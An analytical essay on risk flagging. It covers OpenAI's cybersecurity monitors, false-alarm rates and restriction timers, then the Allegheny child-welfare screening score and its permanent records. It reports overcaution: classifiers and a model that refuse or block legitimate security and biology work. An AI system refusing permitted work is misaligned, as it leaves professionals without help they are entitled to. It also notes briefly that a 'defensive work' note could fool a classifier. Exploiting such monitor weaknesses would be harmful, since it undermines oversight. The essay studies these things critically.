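OpenAI's general safety rules for the API currently cover risky biology and chemistry. An organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests first gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, it loses access to GPT-5. For a "high confidence" violation by one user, OpenAI blocks that user's identifier completely and "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It also asks app owners to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Requiring high confidence should make mistakes rare, but OpenAI cannot currently undo those that occur.

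### How often the cybersecurity monitor is wrong

The monitor for GPT-5.3-Codex works in two stages. A fast classifier picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then decides whether the content is low-risk, high-risk or plainly harmful. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on difficult examples that experts had labelled by hand:

| Content | Share of risky examples that the monitor caught | Share of its flags that were correct |
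|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 76 of every 100 responses that the monitor flagged were false alarms. OpenAI chose to catch as many dangerous exchanges as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block low-risk work.

These figures don't measure how often the monitor is wrong in everyday use, where the share of correct flags could be higher or lower than 24%. OpenAI filled the test with borderline cases and with attacks that had gotten past an earlier version, so ordinary requests should be easier to judge. But risky requests are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic, which lowers the share of correct flags, as in the earlier example of one dangerous user in 10,000.

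The monitor can correctly flag content from a harmless person. It classifies content, and "high-risk" content includes advanced attack techniques that penetration testers (people whom companies pay to break into their systems) use every week, so even a perfect monitor would flag them constantly. OpenAI acknowledges that valuable work is likely to trigger the monitor and calls account-level enforcement "relatively coarse-grained". False alarms also waste reviewers' time, which can delay the discovery of a real attacker.

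OpenAI says the cybersecurity safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and that they can cause friction for harmless users. If the share of blocks that were mistakes stayed the same, the number of mistakes would also have risen about tenfold. OpenAI's figure does not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

### The flagged Codex users of February 2026

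When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it was still calibrating the system. At the time, it rerouted some flagged requests to GPT-5.2, an older and less capable model. Within days, users complained that their requests were being rerouted without notice. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, includes a log from 12 February showing that GPT-5.2 had handled a request meant for GPT-5.3-Codex. The user had first noticed that the assistant felt slower and different, and later wrote that the problem had returned even after an identity check.

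In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, another user complained of "false triggers about cybersecurity" and pasted what reads like a company notice, with instructions for affected people to verify their identity and a promise that Codex would start notifying them when it rerouted their requests. So OpenAI seems to have begun rerouting requests before it had a proper way to tell people. Other users blamed a bug in the flagging, which they believed OpenAI had since fixed. The log is good evidence that the switch happened, but it doesn't show why, and none of this shows how many people OpenAI flagged by mistake.

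Complaints continued after February. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), an article on an independent blog about Codex, describes an April report from a developer who got a warning while tidying up a user interface, with no security-related prompts. OpenAI staff replied that the report would help them tune the classifier. By August, Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, had collected reports that everyday programming words such as "token" and "sync" triggered the classifier, and that the warning then appeared in unrelated sessions. These users cannot see what triggered the classifier, so they may be wrong about the words. They are probably right about the unrelated sessions, because OpenAI described the account-level checks that way in June.

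Vaughan advises developers to add a note to their project files saying that all the work is defensive. The note might help, but an attacker can add the same one, so a classifier that gave it much weight would be easy to fool.

### What a restarting timer does

New activity can extend the checks, so a user's restriction may last much longer than the timer behind it. OpenAI has not published its formula, so this model is only an illustration. Suppose that harmless work sets off flags at random, at an average rate of *r* per day, and that each flag restarts a timer of *w* days. The account is unrestricted only if the past *w* days contain no flags, which has probability e^(−rw). In the long run, the account is therefore restricted for a share 1 − e^(−rw) of the time.

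A restricted spell lasts (e^(rw) − 1)/r days on average. To see why, note that a free spell lasts until the next flag, which takes 1/r days on average. Free spells make up a share e^(−rw) of all time, so a free spell and a restricted spell together last e^(rw)/r days on average. Subtracting the 1/r free days gives the average length of the restricted spell.

The table uses a seven-day timer, taken from the API rules. The last two columns show less strict designs. In one, the timer runs for seven days and new flags don't affect it. In the other, the account is restricted only while it has at least five flags from the past seven days.

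| False flags per day | Average spell if the timer restarts | Time restricted if the timer restarts | Time restricted if it does not restart | Time restricted if it takes five flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 days | 50% | 41% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 64 days | 97% | 78% | 27% |
| 1 | 3 years | 99.9% | 88% | 83% |

With a restarting timer, ten times as many flags make the average spell about a hundred times longer. A person with one false flag every ten days is restricted half the time, while a person with one a day hardly ever gets out, although both are harmless. The timer in effect waits for a quiet week, and someone who works in security every day may not have one. (The three-year figure assumes that this person never takes a week's holiday.)

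OpenAI mentions a high volume of requests and thresholds, so its actual system is probably closer to the last column than to the restarting timer. The threshold makes a very large difference for people who occasionally trigger false flags, but a much smaller one for people who trigger them daily.

Extending the checks could also mean adding time to the remaining period instead of restarting it. If each flag added a week, an account that averaged more than one flag a week would accumulate restricted time faster than that time expired, and in the long run it would almost always be restricted.

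A timer that does not restart limits each period of checks to a week, but it also ends the checks on an attacker who is in the middle of an attack. If the account were flagged once a day, it would be free of checks for an average of one day in every eight, which might be enough for the attacker. OpenAI therefore has a sensible reason to keep checking an account while the worrying activity continues.

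A score that decays would be a reasonable compromise. Suppose each flag adds one point and the total halves every seven days. After six days without a flag, a score of 10 has fallen to about 5.5, and one new flag raises it only to 6.5. With a restarting timer, the same flag would erase all six days of progress. If the checks applied only above 8 points, a person with one false flag every two days would average about 5 points and usually be unrestricted. A person with one a day would average about 10 and still be restricted most of the time, since no timer can fully make up for a classifier that keeps making the same mistake.

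### When a flag makes the system stricter

The calculation so far leaves out the kind of feedback loop that Anthropic's more sensitive filters could start, in which a restriction itself produces more false flags. Suppose a user normally triggers 0.1 false flags a day, and this triples to 0.3 under restriction. With the restarting seven-day timer, the average spell grows from 10 days to 24, and the share of time under restriction rises from 50% to 70%. For someone who starts at 0.5 flags a day, tripling the rate lengthens the average spell from 64 days to about 66 years. That last figure is unrealistic, but it shows how sharply such a loop can lengthen restrictions.

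OpenAI has built half of such a loop. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September, so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. These refusals could lead to more flags, because people tend to rephrase a refused request, and OpenAI's help page advises them to try again with a narrower version. A penetration tester who needs four attempts to get one answer gives the monitor that assigns the flags four requests to check instead of one. That monitor is separate from the model, however, and OpenAI has not said whether a refused request counts against the account, so a stricter model does not necessarily produce more flags.

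OpenAI could fairly easily settle the details that determine whether the loop occurs in practice. For instance, it could count several attempts at the same task as one event, and use the ordinary standard when deciding whether to extend a restriction, even if the model answers more cautiously in the meantime.

### Vetted access for professionals

OpenAI's main remedy for people whose work looks dangerous is to find out who they are. An identity check or an employer's confirmation provides evidence from outside the chats, as the text messages did in the Florida case. OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, has two levels. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking software for flaws. Daybreak Red also covers penetration testing and the development of working attacks, on systems the user has permission to test.

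Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan, turn on stricter account security, register a physical security key and pass an identity check. OpenAI may still refuse them. Red, the level meant for penetration testing, is normally open only to approved businesses and other organisations. Freelance penetration testers therefore usually cannot apply for it, even though their requests are among the most likely to trigger flags.

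Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Users must switch Daybreak on, and Blue does not reduce refusals on some of OpenAI's strongest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI warns that safety messages can still appear after approval, even on clearly defensive requests. Some caution is justified, because a verified name does not prove good intentions. OpenAI lists attackers who pass its vetting among the remaining risks.

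Users can also lose approval if they turn off the required security settings, and turning them back on does not automatically restore it. Support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain why it failed. The programme is not available in every region. OpenAI once removed access from some Blue users after correcting a technical fault in its verification process, and apologised for what it called its own error. Those users had to apply again, with no guarantee of regaining access.

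Vaughan relays complaints that accounts flagged by mistake were at times blocked from the verification process. If the complaints are accurate, the false flags kept those users from using the official remedy for them. Vaughan advises applying before the need arises, which is sound but doesn't much help someone who first learns of the programme from a warning banner.

Biologists have fewer options. In June, OpenAI limited applications for biology access to eligible researchers at approved organisations. In the forum thread *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a researcher on one of ChatGPT's most expensive plans complains of being "limited for half of my work" and asks why individuals with identity documents and background checks cannot apply. The toxicologist would also be ineligible if the poison centre is not an approved organisation, despite years of experience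 and a clean record.

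## The Allegheny child-welfare score: records that never expire

OpenAI's account-level checks depend on recent activity, so their effect on a harmless user may fade with time. But Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives families a risk score that draws partly on records with no time limit. If a parent accused of neglect once spent a night in the county jail, that night still counts twenty years later, even if they were never convicted.

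Allegheny County includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents. When someone reports a child to its hotline, a call screener decides whether to screen in the report, meaning send it for investigation. State law requires an investigation of alleged abuse, so screeners decide only on the other reports, which mostly allege neglect. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) has helped them decide since August 2016.

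Before then, screeners could search the county's records on a family, but they had little guidance on how to use them. According to the county Department of Human Services' web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, screeners were screening out 27% of the highest-risk cases and screening in 48% of the lowest-risk ones.

### From county records to a score

The software works in four steps:

1. It looks up everyone named in the report in the county's data warehouse. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the warehouse links 21 sources, including child-protection files, publicly funded mental-health and drug treatment, and bookings at the county jail.
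2. For each child, a statistical model estimates the probability that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal into foster care within two years.
3. The software converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers 5% of the past cases that the developers used for comparison, so a 20 puts a child in the top 5%.
4. The software picks out the highest score among the children in the household and ignores the rest.

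In April 2024, Allegheny County DHS described the rules then in force for using that highest score. If the score is 18 or more and a child under 16 lives in the household, the screener sees the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number, and the software defaults to an investigation. If the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven, it defaults to no investigation. In all other cases, the screener sees the number and decides. Supervisors can override both defaults.

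In *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019) describe building the second version of the model with 451 possible predictors and 45,801 records from 2010 to 2014. Each record covered one child in one report that the county had investigated. LASSO, a statistical method that discards predictors that add little, kept 126 of the predictors.

When the developers tested the model on cases that had not been used to build it, the high-risk rule labeled about a quarter of the reports high-risk. Just under half of those reports led to a foster care placement within two years, and they made up just over half of all the reports that ended in a placement. About one in five of all the tested reports therefore led to a placement, so a high-risk label multiplies the odds of placement by a little over three. The label is much weaker evidence than a flag in the earlier invented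 example, but it is right about half the time because the county's base rate is far higher.

### A label that the agency helps to produce

The developers trained the model to predict foster placement as a proxy for danger at home. Allegheny County DHS's current page about the tool describes the score as the likelihood of "a child experiencing harm within two years". These are not quite the same, because some children come to harm without anyone noticing, and a court may remove a child who would have been safe at home. *AI Mismatches* (2025) also points out that placement stands in for long-term maltreatment, whereas welfare workers concentrate on whether the child is safe now.

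The agency also helps produce this label. Its investigators visit the home and gather the evidence, and its staff decide whether to open a case, which can end in a court-ordered removal. If a high score made investigators more suspicious, it could help cause the placement it predicted.

The county replies that investigators and caseworkers never see the score. They also work in regional offices, away from the screeners. This is a good answer to the worry that the score will make investigators suspicious, but the score can still influence which children are removed from their homes, because it affects which homes investigators visit. Each investigation can also add entries to the records, such as an opened case, which the model will use the next time someone reports the family.

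The timing limits how far this feedback loop could have affected the second version. The developers followed the children in their data until 31 July 2016, and the tool went live in August, so its scores can't have influenced those placements, though human screeners' earlier decisions did. Any later version trained on reports made after August 2016 will have labels that the tool helped to produce.

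Vaithianathan and colleagues accept that their model might be predicting how the system responds instead of the underlying danger. To check, they compared the scores with records from the hospital that most children in the county use. Children in high-risk reports had 1.73 times the odds of later hospital treatment for an injury. The figure was 1.41 for Black children and 1.89 for other children.

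So the score is related to real harm, though less strongly for Black children. The developers also looked at cancer, which the score shouldn't predict. They found no clear link overall, but among children who were not Black, the odds of cancer treatment were 1.68 times as high in the high-risk group. Some of the link with injuries may therefore come from something more general, such as poor health or how often families use the hospital.

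### "Ever-in" features

Some predictors in the second version expire. The model counts the reports about a child in the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and the months that certain people on the report have spent in jail over the past one, two or three years. Other predictors, the "ever-in" features, record only whether something has ever happened, such as whether the alleged perpetrator has ever been in the county jail or whether a parent has ever been on juvenile probation.

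Several other predictors are just as permanent, including the mother's age when the child was born and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery. The number of earlier reports alleging medical neglect can rise but never fall. The overall score can still fall, because older reports drop out of the counts of recent ones and children grow older. But a family can never lose an increase that comes from a permanent predictor.

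The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) audited the tool with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a research organisation whose work truth commissions and criminal tribunals have used. They published the results in 2023, in the ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*. The county had given them anonymised records of reports from 2010 to 2014 and the weights of the model it was using in July 2021, which the auditors call version 2.1. They counted how many households included someone with each kind of permanent mark:

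| Someone in the household has ever had contact with | Households with a Black member | Other households |
|---|---|---|
| The county jail | 65% | 40% |
| Juvenile probation | 27% | 9% |
| Public benefits | 97% | 80% |

The first version of the tool used the benefits records, but the developers left them out of the second because the data had changed. A screener can learn very little about which children are in danger from a mark that 97% of one group and 80% of the other carry. These databases also miss wealthier families, who can pay for private treatment and leave no record with the county. Critics cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* therefore worry that the tool increases scrutiny of people for being poor.

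The auditors then retrained the model without the ever-in features, and its AUC fell from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC measures how well a score ranks cases, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. In 1,000 random pairs of one child who later entered foster care and one who did not, the original model would give the child who entered care the higher score about 739 times, and the retrained model about 737 times.

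The county could apparently drop its permanent marks with almost no loss of average accuracy, probably because other predictors contain much of the same information. A parent with a jail record may also have spent recent months in jail or been reported to the hotline before, and the model can use those records instead. A family's past would therefore still affect its score after the marks were deleted.

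An average can hide a loss in rare cases. Suppose a man served a sentence long ago for injuring a child, and nothing else in his records looks worrying. A screener would want to know about the conviction, but a rule that deleted everything after three years would remove it. The ever-in-jail feature preserves it poorly, because it gives this man the same value as someone who spent a night in jail on a minor charge that prosecutors later dropped. Recording what happened and when would keep the useful information.

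A permanent mark can matter much more to an individual family than the change in AUC suggests. The auditors found people whose data differed only in whether the alleged perpetrator had ever used the county's behavioural-health services. Those with that history scored up to three points higher, a difference that can raise a 15 to an 18, the score at which investigation becomes the default. According to HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool*, the ACLU became involved after the US Department of Justice grew concerned that the tool was "forever flagging" parents with disabilities. The same page lists race among the tool's inputs, but the developers say it is not a predictor.

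In 2018, Pennsylvania law also began to allow counties to keep records in their own databases after the state had removed them from its own. Abuse reports from before 2015 are missing from the county's research data because the county deleted them under its former practice.

### One score for a whole household

The ACLU gives the example of a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15 who score 5, 10 and 18. The child-welfare report is about the five-year-old, but the 15-year-old's score of 18 puts the whole household under the high-risk protocol.

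Giving each household the highest score among its children pushes household scores up. Scores of 18 to 20 cover 15% of individual children. If the scores of three siblings were independent, the chance that at least one would fall in that range would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings share many of the same records, so the real increase is smaller. In the auditors' data, the high-risk protocol would have covered 33% of households with a Black member and 20% of other households. Family size doesn't explain the difference, because Black households also had higher average scores than other households with the same number of children.

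There is a reasonable argument for using the highest score, since an investigator visits the whole home and the county required screeners to consider every child on a report long before it had the tool. If the 15-year-old is in danger, a low score for the five-year-old is no reason to stay away. But a screener who saw all three scores could still consider the danger to the 15-year-old, and would also know that the child the report was about had the lowest score.

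Household scoring and ever-in features compound each other, because the more people a report names, the more likely one of them was once in jail or on probation. In reports that named five or more people, the tool would have recommended investigating 47.4% of Black households and 30% of other households, a gap of 17.4 percentage points. Without the ever-in features, the gap would have been 15.6 points. Making these records expire is an easy improvement, but about nine-tenths of the gap has other causes, including the records that do expire and the household rule itself.

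### Which version the county uses now

The county probably uses version 3 of the tool. The ACLU reported in 2023 that the county had moved to this version, which includes mental-health diagnoses. The auditors believed several of the design choices they had criticised were still in place. A 2026 article co-written by two of the tool's developers still calls version 3 the most recent, and the county's current page describes the tool as in use without naming a version.

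The 2026 article dates version 3 to July 2019, but two years later the county gave the ACLU a model that the auditors call version 2.1. The two version numbers may refer to the same model. The audit's percentages come from reports made between 2010 and 2014, so they may not hold for the families the county scores today.

### Racial gaps before and after the tool

The best evidence in the tool's favour comes from *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026). The study compared how screeners treated reports about Black and White children before and after the tool was introduced. It covered 79,725 reports, mostly of neglect, made between January 2010 and September 2019.

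| Gap between reports about Black and White children | Before the tool | Reduction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Screened in, all reports | 10.9 points | 3.3 points (31%) |
| Screened in, comparing similar reports with equal scores | 6.4 points | 3.1 points (48%) |
| Screened in, highest-risk reports | 9.2 points | 6.0 points (65%) |
| Child removed within three months | 3.5 points | 1.7 points (48%) |

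In a before-and-after comparison, some other change can look like the effect of the tool. For removals, the researchers could partly guard against this by using abuse reports as a control group. The county investigates every abuse report regardless of its score, so a general change in how it treated Black families should have appeared there too. Screening has no such control group, because the county screens in every abuse report. The result for removals is less certain than the others, because it is statistically significant only at the looser 10% level.

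The overall racial gap in screening fell sharply when the tool arrived and later widened again, but the reduction among the highest-risk reports lasted. The software sends these reports to investigation by default, which probably explains much of the lasting reduction. Missed cases, in which screeners dismissed a report but a child involved entered foster care within six months, fell by 22% for White children and 11% for Black children. The tool seems to have narrowed the racial gap partly by identifying more high-risk White children whom screeners would previously have missed.

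These findings are consistent with the ACLU's, because a biased score can still improve on human decisions that are more biased. The auditors showed that the tool labels Black households high-risk more often than others, and Rittenhouse and colleagues showed that the county treated Black and White families more differently when screeners worked without the tool.

Two of the three researchers built the tool and still work with the county, so their results call for some caution. The reductions are also smaller than those in an earlier draft. Allegheny County DHS quoted falls from that draft of 83% in the highest-risk screening gap and 73% in the removal gap, though the measures were not identical. A separate evaluation commissioned by the county also found smaller racial differences, but Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023) attributes them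 to the tool together with "surrounding policy and practice changes".

None of this evidence tests whether old records should expire. Before August 2016, screeners could look up a family's old records by hand, and afterwards the tool summarised them. The county has never compared the tool with a version whose records expire, so a tool that ignored old jail stays might have narrowed the gaps by more or by less. The study also measures removals only within three or six months of a report, whereas a permanent record might cause harm over many years.

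### Two randomised trials

Randomised trials are better at separating a score's effect from other influences. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a 17-month trial of a similar tool, covering 4,681 children in a large Colorado county. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. They could see a score from 1 to 20 for some households, chosen at random, and no score for the others. A family reported again stayed in its original group.

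Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Children in the group without scores averaged 0.17 admissions each, so the difference is about one admission for every 30 children. If the score had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7% of the time, so the result is promising but not certain. A broader index that combined six kinds of hospital visit also improved, and an improvement at least that large would occur just under 5% of the time if the score had no effect. Hospital records are a much better test than foster placements, because the child-welfare agency doesn't produce them.

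With the score, the teams did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. Their notes suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they could spend more time on the new allegation and on whether the family's circumstances had changed. If this is right, a summary of old records can help people notice that a family has changed. The teams also investigated low-scoring Black children much less often than before, at about the same rate as other low-scoring children. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

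The trial can't show whether permanent records are harmful, because workers could look up family histories in both groups. The Colorado tool also didn't make investigation the default, and its model relied mainly on child-welfare records. It did not use the jail and behavioural-health records that the ACLU criticised, yet its AUC was 0.76, about the same as Allegheny's. Its developers had far more cases to train on, about 500,000, which may have made up for the missing records.

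Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, tested a score at a later stage, when supervisors in Northampton County decided which cases needed closer scrutiny. Over 14 months and 4,752 child referrals, the researchers randomized whether supervisors received a score along with the usual case records. Access to the score led to more foster placements and more services for the children at highest predicted risk, but little changed for lower-risk children. There were fewer new reports of maltreatment afterwards, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

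Fewer new reports could mean that children were safer, but part of the fall may reflect that some of them were no longer living at home. The rise in placements also matters for Allegheny, because it shows that when the people handling a case can see a score, it can change the outcome that such tools predict. If Northampton County later used those placements to check or retrain a model, the score would look more accurate partly because supervisors had acted on it. Allegheny's rule that investigators never see the score is therefore worth keeping.

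Like the Colorado trial, this one compared having a score with having none, and supervisors had the usual case records either way. To test the effect of never expiring records, a county would have to give some households a score based on all their records and others a score that ignored old ones, then follow both groups for several years. Caseworkers seem to have noticed the problem. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found from transcripts of their discussions that one reason they gave for disagreeing with a score was that the algorithm put too much weight on the past.

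### "Ever asked about poisons" or "asked last week"

A company that runs an AI assistant faces the same choice when it decides what to store about a user. A record that the user has ever asked about poisons works like the jail feature, while a record that they asked last week works like the count of reports in the past 90 days. OpenAI designed its account-level checks and safety summaries to be temporary, but Anthropic may keep classification scores for seven years, which is long enough to create a nearly permanent record.

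In this invented example, a harmless user has a 1% chance each month of asking something that looks like preparation for a poisoning, and a dangerous user has a 10% chance. If the months are independent, the probability of having a mark after *n* months is 1 − 0.99ⁿ for a harmless user and 1 − 0.9ⁿ for a dangerous one. The last column shows how much the mark multiplies the odds that the user is dangerous. In the last row, four people share an account, which counts as dangerous if one of them is.

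| What the profile records | Harmless accounts with the mark | Dangerous accounts with the mark | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in the past month | 1% | 10% | 10 |
| Asked in the past year | 11% | 72% | 6.3 |
| Ever asked, after five years | 45% | 99.8% | 2.2 |
| Ever asked, after five years, four people sharing | 91% | almost 100% | 1.1 |

A permanent mark eventually flags nearly every dangerous user, but it also flags more and more harmless ones, until it is very weak evidence of danger. A mark in the one-month record is much better evidence, but at any given time that record misses nine out of ten dangerous users. A list of dates would be more useful than either. Over five years, the dangerous user would ask in about six different months and the harmless one probably in one or none, but a permanent mark shows only whether a user ever asked.

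A toxicologist who asks about lethal doses every week needs the record to include the reason for asking. A shorter record or a list of dates would not help.

Shared accounts are harder for an assistant to handle than households are for the county. The AFST scores each child separately and then uses the highest score, but an assistant may be unable to tell which family member is typing. If the toxicologist's family shares one login, the profile could combine a question about lethal doses, a teenager's furious message about a teacher and a grandparent's question about where to buy weedkiller, and so make it look as if one very dangerous person wrote them all.

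## Wrong scores in Allegheny and the people who could override them

A mistaken profile does less harm if the person using it can check it against other information. Allegheny County offers unusually good evidence on this, because a software fault gave its call screeners thousands of wrong scores in the tool's first years. The screeners did not know about the fault, but they could read each family's records and disagree with the score.

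### What went wrong

The fault appeared in the first version of the tool, which combined two models. One estimated the chance of foster placement, as the later versions do, and the other estimated the chance that someone would report the child again. The screener saw only the household's highest score. Much as in the later high-risk protocol, a placement score of 18 or more triggered a "mandatory" flag that only a supervisor could override.

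To calculate a score, the software looked up the family in the county's databases, and some of these lookups wrongly returned zero. A mother with four earlier reports could appear to have none. According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), the problem lasted until February 2019.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores on the screen with scores recalculated afterwards from corrected records. A 2022 follow-up with the same main title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova), covers 10,946 reports from the tool's first 17 months. The screen showed too low a score for 53% of them, too high a score for 24% and exactly the right score for 22%. Many of the errors were small, and only 10% of cases were off by more than five points. But a small error can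 push a score below 18, so the fault did much more damage to the flags:

| | Screen showed the flag | Screen showed no flag |
|---|---|---|
| Report should have had the flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Report should not have had the flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault therefore hid 69% of the flags that should have appeared and added very few incorrect ones. It mostly acted like accidental forgetting, because it removed parts of a family's past from the score.

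### What the screeners did with wrong scores

Screeners based their decisions on more than the displayed score. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then opened a case for services in more than half of the cases scored too low that screeners had sent them, compared with 15% of the others. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, at least by the agency's standards. Even when a placement score was more than 12 points too low, screeners sent high-risk children's cases for investigation about as often as when the flag appeared.

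This does not mean that the screeners noticed the errors, because someone who relied only on the call and the records would have produced much the same pattern. But Fogliato and colleagues found that the screeners' decisions did change when the tool arrived. The screeners began to investigate 77% of the reports that deserved a flag, up from 65%, and 49% of the rest, down from 61%. They investigated the reports that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. Most of the reports with a missing flag still showed fairly high scores, and the researchers suggest that the tool may also have made screeners pay more attention to warning signs in the records.

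For user risk profiles, the more worrying error is flagging a harmless person. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that screeners investigated 57% of wrongly flagged cases, compared with 66% of all flagged cases, so they were somewhat less likely to follow a wrong flag than a right one. Wrong flags may still have done harm. The follow-up estimated that a wrong flag multiplied the odds of an investigation by about 2.4 compared with similar unflagged reports, and that these investigations led to services less often. With only 41 wrongly flagged reports, the increase in odds missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance, and they treat the pattern as a hint that screeners deferred to the flag.

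The fault created a natural experiment by accidentally changing the scores some screeners saw, but an imperfect one, because the errors were not random. The researchers could partly predict the size of an error from the details of the case, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Families with wrongly low scores may have differed from other families in ways that screeners could hear on the phone. The recalculated score is also only the one the model should have displayed, and a correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child.

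### Why they could disagree

The lookups failed, but the records were intact, so a screener who opened the county's database could see the mother's four earlier reports. The screener had also heard the new allegation from the caller. Screeners took 25 to 35 minutes on average to handle a call and write it up, which left time to notice that a low score didn't fit the family's history.

The order of work probably helped too. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) reports that caseworkers gathered the information and made a recommendation before they ran the tool. They therefore already had an opinion to compare with the score when they saw it. A supervisor then reviewed the whole report and could send someone to the home for a preliminary check.

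Many screeners had also learned the job without a score, and that skill may be lost as they retire. Cheng and Chouldechova found that newer screeners' decisions followed the scores more closely than those of colleagues who had worked there before the tool. But they found no evidence that experience affected how well screeners made up for wrong scores. This is mildly reassuring, although even the newer screeners worked alongside many people who had done the job without scores.

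The tool displayed no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that if it had listed "earlier reports: 0", a screener might have spotted the fault at once, or might have trusted the zero and never opened the database.

### How screeners narrowed the racial gap

Screeners also disagreed with the tool in ways that affected Black and White families differently. Cheng and colleagues compared the screeners' real decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every report that scored 15 or more and dismissing the rest. After they published their results, the county sent them corrected data and different rules for choosing which reports to include. The new results are in Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*.

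In the corrected data, following the score alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of White children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Screeners who had the score investigated 50.2% of Black children and 43.1% of White children, a gap of 7.1 points.

Part of this difference comes from the choice of cut-off. The researchers chose 15 partly because it would have led to about as many investigations as the screeners' decisions did. In the corrected data, however, 59% of these children would have been investigated under the imaginary policy, while the screeners investigated 47%. Fogliato and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the number of investigations the same, and they still find a wider gap for the score alone. The screeners therefore appear to have narrowed the gap, though by exactly how much depends on the method.

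A narrower gap is an improvement only if the screeners were not dismissing children in danger, and the evidence on accuracy is poor. The score alone was right slightly more often than the screeners in the original data (51.0% against 46.5%), but slightly less often in the corrected data (48.4% against 50.4%). The researchers no longer think the comparison shows which is more accurate. It also relies partly on foster placements, which the agency helps bring about.

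### Why workers discounted old records

To find out why screeners disagreed with the tool, Cheng and colleagues watched and interviewed 13 caseworkers and supervisors in July 2021. Nine of them thought the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services, the courts or the child-welfare office, and too low if they had little. Black families in the county have more records of such contact on average, so a screener who gives those records less weight will tend to narrow the racial gap without considering race. Five caseworkers, however, said they thought about whether racial bias had affected who was reported and what the records contained.

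One caseworker described a family that the county had just investigated and found to be looking after its children well. An anonymous caller then repeated the allegation, and the family's score was high again. The caseworker knew that the first investigation had cleared the parents, so the second call added almost no information, but having been cleared apparently did little to lower their score.

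In another case, a judge had asked the office to look into the family of a child already in custody. The family had used public behavioural-health services more than 50 times. The caseworker correctly predicted a high score, and it was 20. The caseworker wanted to dismiss the report because an investigation would achieve nothing while the child was locked up.

Workers could also disagree with the score in the other direction. One recommended investigating a family with a score of 11 because a drug allegation, young children, a recent truancy report and untreated dental problems looked serious together.

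These interviews took place about three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a later version of the tool. The researchers also showed the workers statistics on the racial gap before asking about fairness, which may have encouraged flattering explanations. The accounts are plausible, but they don't measure how much each reason contributed.

### Three comparisons of the racial gap

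Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the tool reduced the racial gap in screening, while Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change. Stapleton and colleagues found that the score alone would have made the gap much wider. These results are easier to reconcile when the three ways of making decisions stand side by side:

| Racial gap in investigations, in percentage points | Workers before the tool | Workers with the score | Score alone |
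|---|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| Fogliato and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | about 7.6 | not estimated |

The first two columns show what changed when workers received the score. The last two show what workers added to the score, and both studies that estimated this found that workers narrowed the gap. A tool with a large gap of its own can still leave the final gap unchanged or smaller if workers use it selectively.

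The studies disagree mainly about the change from before the tool to after it, with estimates ranging from no change to a fall of about three points. They also cover different years and count different units. Rittenhouse and colleagues cover 2010 to 2019, while the other two studies start in 2015 and stop by mid-2018. Fogliato and colleagues count whole reports and compare those that include a Black child with all others, whereas Stapleton and colleagues count individual Black and White children.

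In the 2020 study by De-Arteaga and colleagues, investigations of the highest-risk cases rose for both races after the tool came into use, but slightly more for White children. That fits the later finding that the most lasting reduction was among the highest-risk reports. The tool seems not to have widened the gap and may have narrowed it, but letting the score decide alone would probably have widened it.

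### What caseworkers said when they saw a score

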